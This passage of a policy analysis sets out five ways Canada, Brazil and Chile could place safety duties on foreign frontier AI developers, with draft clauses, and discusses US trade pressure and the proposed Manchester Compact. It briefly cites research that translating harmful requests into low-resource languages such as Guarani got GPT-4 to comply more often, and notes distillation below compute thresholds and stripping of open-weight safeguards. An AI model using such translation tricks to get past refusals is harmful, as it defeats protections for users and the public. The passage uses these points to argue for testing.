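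The American findings on digital trade rested on only two complaints, about Pix and about confidential court orders to American social media companies, according to the Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026). Brazil had an interest in describing the case narrowly, but it was citing the American notice. In that notice, the United States also declined, "at this time", to make findings on the Supreme Court's ruling about platforms or on Brazil's limits on data transfers, which leaves room for a wider case later.

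The tariff still matters for an AI law because the American complaint covered the fines and suspensions that Brazilian judges had imposed on companies that disobeyed court orders. Brazil would need similar measures to enforce PL 2338 against a foreign laboratory, and a deputy could reasonably expect the first suspension of an American chatbot to cause another trade dispute.

It is harder to show that this expectation has changed the bill. Motta postponed the Chamber's vote eight days after USTR's formal determination against Brazil in June 2026, but the reasons Lins reported were domestic, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

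In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and two days later the Canadian government announced that it would cancel the tax so that the talks could resume. This makes it plausible that Canadian ministers consider how the United States will react when they plan AI rules. It does not show that they abandoned a duty on frontier developers for that reason, and AIDA had already died when Trump broke off the talks.

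Canada and Mexico are also bound by their trade agreement with the United States, which forbids each country to demand a program's source code as a condition of importing or selling it, though a regulator can ask for the code in a specific investigation. A law therefore can't require every developer to hand over its code before release, but it can require developers to test a model and report the results.

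Smaller economies are probably easier for the United States to pressure. In *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, St. Louis (2026) argues that Trump used the threat of tariffs to push countries into trade agreements that target their digital and other policies. St. Louis works for Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that opposes those agreements. In a framework announced in November 2025, Argentina agreed not to discriminate against American digital services. A duty on all frontier developers would not formally discriminate, but the United States could object that nearly all the companies it covered in Argentina were American. Chile's new government has said it looks to the United States and Singapore as models for its AI bill, which may reflect its own preference for light rules more than any threat.

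These countries also fear losing access to models. In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory and to restrict exports of chips and other American technology to them. Companies can also withdraw on their own. In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. AI developers can close an API to a country, and they released 45 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025 through an API.

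Google's behaviour in Canada is evidence against this. The company excluded Canada when it launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023. It released the chatbot there in February 2024, under the new name Gemini, while INDU was still studying the general-purpose duties.

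## Ways to place duties on frontier developers from a country that hosts few of them

Legislators in Canada, Brazil and Chile could place duties on frontier developers in at least five ways: create a separate tier for the most capable models, require copies of safety documents that developers file abroad, set conditions on buyers, impose civil liability, and test models jointly with other countries. Some people in these countries would rather leave frontier safety to the states that host the laboratories, chiefly the United States. Others object that their own populations bear the risk without having a say.

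### Should an importing country regulate frontier safety?

Those who would leave these duties to the host states mainly doubt that other countries have the power to impose them. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* treats loss of control of a very capable AI as the most neglected danger, but argues that "middle powers have little control over that risk in any event". BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an unnamed policy adviser told a closed meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. The United States, by contrast, had just halted the release of an Anthropic model.

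The same month, at a lunch with G7 leaders, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada agreed, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). Evan Solomon had said on taking office that Canada would not regulate alone if the United States and China were not interested (paNOW, *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy*, 2025).

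The other concern is economic. *Finding the balance* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Osler, calls for rules that target specific harms without deterring investment. In Brazil, Aguinaldo Ribeiro said in August that the country must not miss its opportunity in the new digital economy (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).

Gabriela Ramos, a Mexican economist and former senior UNESCO official, took the opposite view in September, arguing that governments should set the rules and that these should account for the interests of people in other countries as well as Americans (Bezerra (2026), in *Apelo por pausa no desenvolvimento de IA expõe limites da autorregulação*). Carney said in June that foreign companies can deploy products that shape Canadian lives, while Canada "lacks the leverage to push back" (AJC (2026)). Andrew Bailey, the governor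 of the Bank of England, told the G20 that frontier AI's risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

The host state also protects itself first. A US executive order of June 2026 gives the government early access to "covered frontier models", nominally by agreement. According to Just Security, the main purpose is to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack. When the administration judged Anthropic's Mythos model too dangerous in the wrong hands, it ordered the company to block foreign users. The block may have stopped some attackers from using the model, but it also shut out Canadian and Brazilian defenders.

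Opinion is divided within each country. Canada's official AI advisers split in early 2026, with industry groups favouring light regulation and academics wanting immediate legislation (Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI task force is split*). The Brazilian law professor Frazão (2026), in *A urgente necessidade de desaceleração dos avanços da IA*, called for an urgent slowdown in AI advances, which goes much further than anything Ribeiro has said in public.

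The adviser in Ottawa was probably right about a pause, since Canada cannot stop a training run in California. Smaller demands might still work, because a laboratory can hand over a safety report or accept a test without changing the model it sells elsewhere. Relying on the host state also assumes that it will act. President Trump vehemently opposed the calls for action that several AI company heads made in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026), and his Justice Department has a task force to challenge state AI laws. An importing country therefore has a weak case for writing its own safety standard, which would duplicate expert work and might be ignored, but a much stronger one for obtaining information and having somebody it can hold responsible.

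### Draft wording for the five options

The clauses below are illustrations, and each would need definitions and a penalty.

| Option | Core wording | Main work for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tier | "A model is a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or if the regulator designates it under published criteria. The regulator must review the figure every year." | Update the test and decide a few borderline cases |
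| Foreign documents | "A developer must give the regulator each framework, risk assessment and incident report that it owes under a listed foreign law, when it files or publishes it there. A developer with no such duty abroad must prepare the documents in the schedule." | Keep the list and read the documents |
| Conditions on buyers | "A public body or operator of an essential service must not use a general-purpose system until it holds the developer's current test results and a promise to report serious incidents." | Write a standard contract and make spot checks |
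| Civil liability | "Anyone who compensates a person for harm from an AI system may recover from the developer of a model in it the share of the loss that a defect in the model caused. No contract may exclude this right." | Almost none, because courts do the work |
| Joint testing | "The developer of a frontier model must give the national institute, or a foreign institute that it names, the access it needs for tests agreed under a listed international arrangement." | Hire specialists and maintain secure facilities |

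### A separate tier for the most capable models

Yoshua Bengio's proposed registry and the EU's rules on systemic risk both use a tier of this kind, and the American executive order calls for metrics to designate covered models. The EU's AI Act also considers a model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

Counting local users helps an importing country because it ties the duty to people the country is responsible for and makes it harder for a laboratory to deny any connection. But a new model has no users before release, when tests are most useful, and a user count doesn't measure what the model can do. It would work better as an additional criterion for the tier than as the only one.

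Compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take one sixty-fourth as many in four years, or about 1.6 × 10^24. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability while staying far below the threshold. The power to designate models is meant for these cases, but a regulator needs some evidence of a model's capability before it can designate it.

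The figure is also hard for outsiders to verify. Most laboratories no longer publish the size of their best models or training datasets, so a regulator in Brasília would largely depend on what the developer declared.

A tier imposes no duties by itself. It would make the most difference in Brazil, where developers now decide whether their own systems pose systemic risk. A presumption of systemic risk based on computation would take that initial decision away from the largest laboratories and trigger the seven requirements of article 30. It would also cover a laboratory that sells in Brazil but stays out of the EU and California.

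### Copies of documents filed elsewhere

California's SB 53 has a domestic version of this idea. The state's emergency office may designate a federal law whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict, and developers can then comply by following that law. Canadian securities regulators have gone further. Since 1991, they have let large American companies sell securities in Canada using disclosure documents that follow American rules. Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, can use foreign regulators' assessments when it decides on medicines and medical devices.

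The approach fits *Regular a IA é disputar quem organiza o nosso futuro* (Albino, 2026), which advises Brazil to build rules that engage with foreign models without copying them.

Developers already publish their safety frameworks, but some of the most useful documents are confidential, such as the internal-use summaries that go to California and the full model reports that signatories of the EU's code of practice send to the AI Office. Canada and Brazil have no right to either. If a bill required developers to send copies, the regulators would not need a treaty to share them. The bill could also make a false statement in a document an offence in the country that receives it, and a Canadian authority would learn of an incident at the same time as California.

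A short local annex could add tests in local languages, since neither California nor New York requires testing in any particular language. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 answered harmful requests much more often when they translated the requests into languages with little training data. One of these was Guarani, which is spoken in Brazil, Argentina, Bolivia and Paraguay. Newer models may do better.

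The obvious weakness is that companies could comply only on paper. The California document that Brazil would receive is a framework the company wrote for itself, and a regulator with no specialists might file it without reading it. The listed laws can also change. The Justice Department may succeed against California's law, and the European Commission has begun to soften and delay parts of the AI Act, according to Just Security. A careful drafter would therefore preserve the duty in its original form even if a foreign legislature repealed or weakened the law behind it.

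### Conditions on public bodies and other buyers

The Canadian government already imposes conditions on its own use of AI. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment, tell people in advance that an automated system will make a decision, and explain the result. Just Security calls for similar rigour for private companies. Under a guideline that takes effect in May 2027, Canada's banking regulator will expect banks to manage the risks of the models they use, including AI models they buy from vendors. In Chile, the public purchasing agency, ChileCompra, includes ethical requirements in its standard tender terms for AI projects.

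These instruments place a statutory duty only on the buyer, which avoids any dispute over whether the statute applies abroad. The buyer must make the request, and the laboratory responds because it wants the sale. Once the laboratory has signed, the buyer has a contract it can enforce, if possible in a local court. Foreign frontier laws do not give a hospital in Toronto or Santiago this remedy.

A government's success in setting contract terms depends largely on its bargaining power, and even the largest buyer may have too little. The US government wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government told its agencies to stop using the models. A Chilean ministry asking for unpublished test results would probably do no better. Several governments using the same contract terms would have a better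 chance.

If every hospital and school board had to obtain documents separately, most would probably collect a standard PDF and mark the requirement as met without checking it. A central register would take less work. The developer would file its documents once, an official with some expertise would read them, and public bodies would buy only listed systems.

### Liability that passes back up the chain

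Brazil's consumer code already lets a supplier that has compensated a consumer recover from others responsible for the damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is closer to what a drafter would need for AI because it treats software as a product and covers makers of defective components. It also lets a court presume a defect if a company withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

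Suppose the bank in São Paulo pays R$2 million to applicants its credit tool unfairly refused, and a court attributes 60% of the loss to a defect in the underlying model. Under the draft clause, the bank could recover R$1.2 million directly from the laboratory, even if the software firm between them had gone bankrupt. The EU's directive would not help these applicants, since it mainly covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A bill based on it would have to add discrimination and financial loss to cover them.

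The power to pass such a law varies by country. Brazil's Congress can legislate on civil law for the whole country, and Chile has no provinces with competing powers. In Canada, private lawsuits are mostly a provincial matter. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld a federal right to sue under competition law in 1989 because it was part of a wider federal scheme. Ottawa could therefore probably include a right to sue in a general AI statute, but probably couldn't create that right in a standalone law.

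Compensation is also easier to enforce abroad than a fine. California's courts can enforce a foreign judgment for a sum of money if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction, but they cannot enforce a foreign fine. A Brazilian bank that was awarded compensation might therefore be able to collect it in San Francisco, but the ANPD could not collect a fine there.

Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and the claimant has to prove that the model caused the loss, rather than its instructions or the data connected to it. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer could pay, which is a problem for the Chilean proposal for civil liability too. Canada requires operators of nuclear power plants to carry financial security of up to C$1 billion for this reason. A bill could also require frontier developers to carry insurance, though insurers have little experience on which to base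 a price.

### Joint testing and the Manchester Compact

Canada, but not Brazil or Chile, was one of the ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Members have tested models together, which lets a small institute contribute its languages or a single speciality instead of building a full laboratory. Of the five options, only this one gives a government evidence about a model from a source other than its developer or a customer. It is also the most expensive. Britain's latest budget put a combined £500 million into frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, far more than Canada has given its institute.

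The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 he said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose the risks they know about and report incidents quickly
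- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. That offer may be more useful than the principles to a government without specialists. The third guardrail would also fill a gap in PL 2338, which does not require an outside assessment.

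The Compact does not yet bind anyone. Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent, and Britain plans to reach an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The Manchester summit is not until November 2027, and *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) warns that Burnham's timetable could shift. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the text or strip it of substance. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis.

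Carney is pressing for something similar. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and listed biological dangers among his concerns (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)). He proposed methods for monitoring AI and a way to share lessons from incidents. In its account of his meeting with Xi Jinping the day before, Canada promised closer cooperation but gave no mechanism or date (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026)).

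Canada signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, an international treaty, in February 2025. In a workshop report from Ivey Business School, Marc Rotenberg, an American AI policy specialist, urged Canada to ratify it and to enact comprehensive legislation. Ratification would do little directly about frontier models, because the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, largely exempts research and development, and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies.

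Non-binding agreements can still have effects if legislatures write them into law. Just Security compares frontier models with dangerous pathogens, for which many states put the World Health Organization's laboratory standards into their laws and regulations. The draft clause on joint testing would do the same for the Compact by making an agreed test a condition of selling a model in the country.

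Brazil, Canada, Mexico and Argentina will have seats at the G20 summit in Manchester, but Chile, Colombia and Peru are not members. Paul Samson, who heads a Canadian research centre on international governance, told paNOW that countries outside the G7 were looking for a G7 member to start such conversations, and that Canada was "a little bit shy" because of Trump and the American technology companies.

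### Laboratories that leave, and models with nobody to notify

A laboratory is more likely to leave a market if compliance delays its releases than if it only has to send copies of existing documents. Withdrawal is possible even for open-weight models: Meta's licence for the image-reading models it released in September 2024 did not grant usage rights to individuals or companies based in the EU. Importing countries can also lose access for reasons outside their control, as happened with the order on Mythos. A bill could limit the harm by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to have a fallback supplier, which would also make a regulator's threat to suspend a laboratory more believable.

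Open-weight models weaken most of the options. A laboratory in another country may publish its model's parameters, appoint no representative and ignore any letters it receives. The rule on buyers would then prohibit a hospital from using the model, because nobody would promise to report incidents. A more sensible rule would let the company that hosts or adapts the model promise to report them, and rely on the developer's published tests. That company, rather than the developer, would usually be liable too.

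Testing is the exception, because a safety institute can download an open-weight model and examine it without permission, and several institutes can divide the work. An institute could then warn buyers about what it found, though by then someone may have removed the model's safeguards.

### Where the clauses could go

Requiring developers to supply foreign documents is the best place to start, because it puts little burden on the regulator or the developers and gives developers little reason to leave. The duty needs a tier that defines which developers must comply. A duty to provide access for testing could follow once the country has people able to do the testing.

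In Brazil, the deputies would have to add these clauses before the bill returns to the Senate, where senators cannot add new ones. Article 30 is the natural place for them. Chile's planned substitute could include them without reviving the risk categories that the science minister dislikes, because the clauses depend on the model and not on its use. Canada has no general AI bill to amend, and Bill C-34 deals with what chatbots tell their users, so duties on frontier models would probably need a separate bill.
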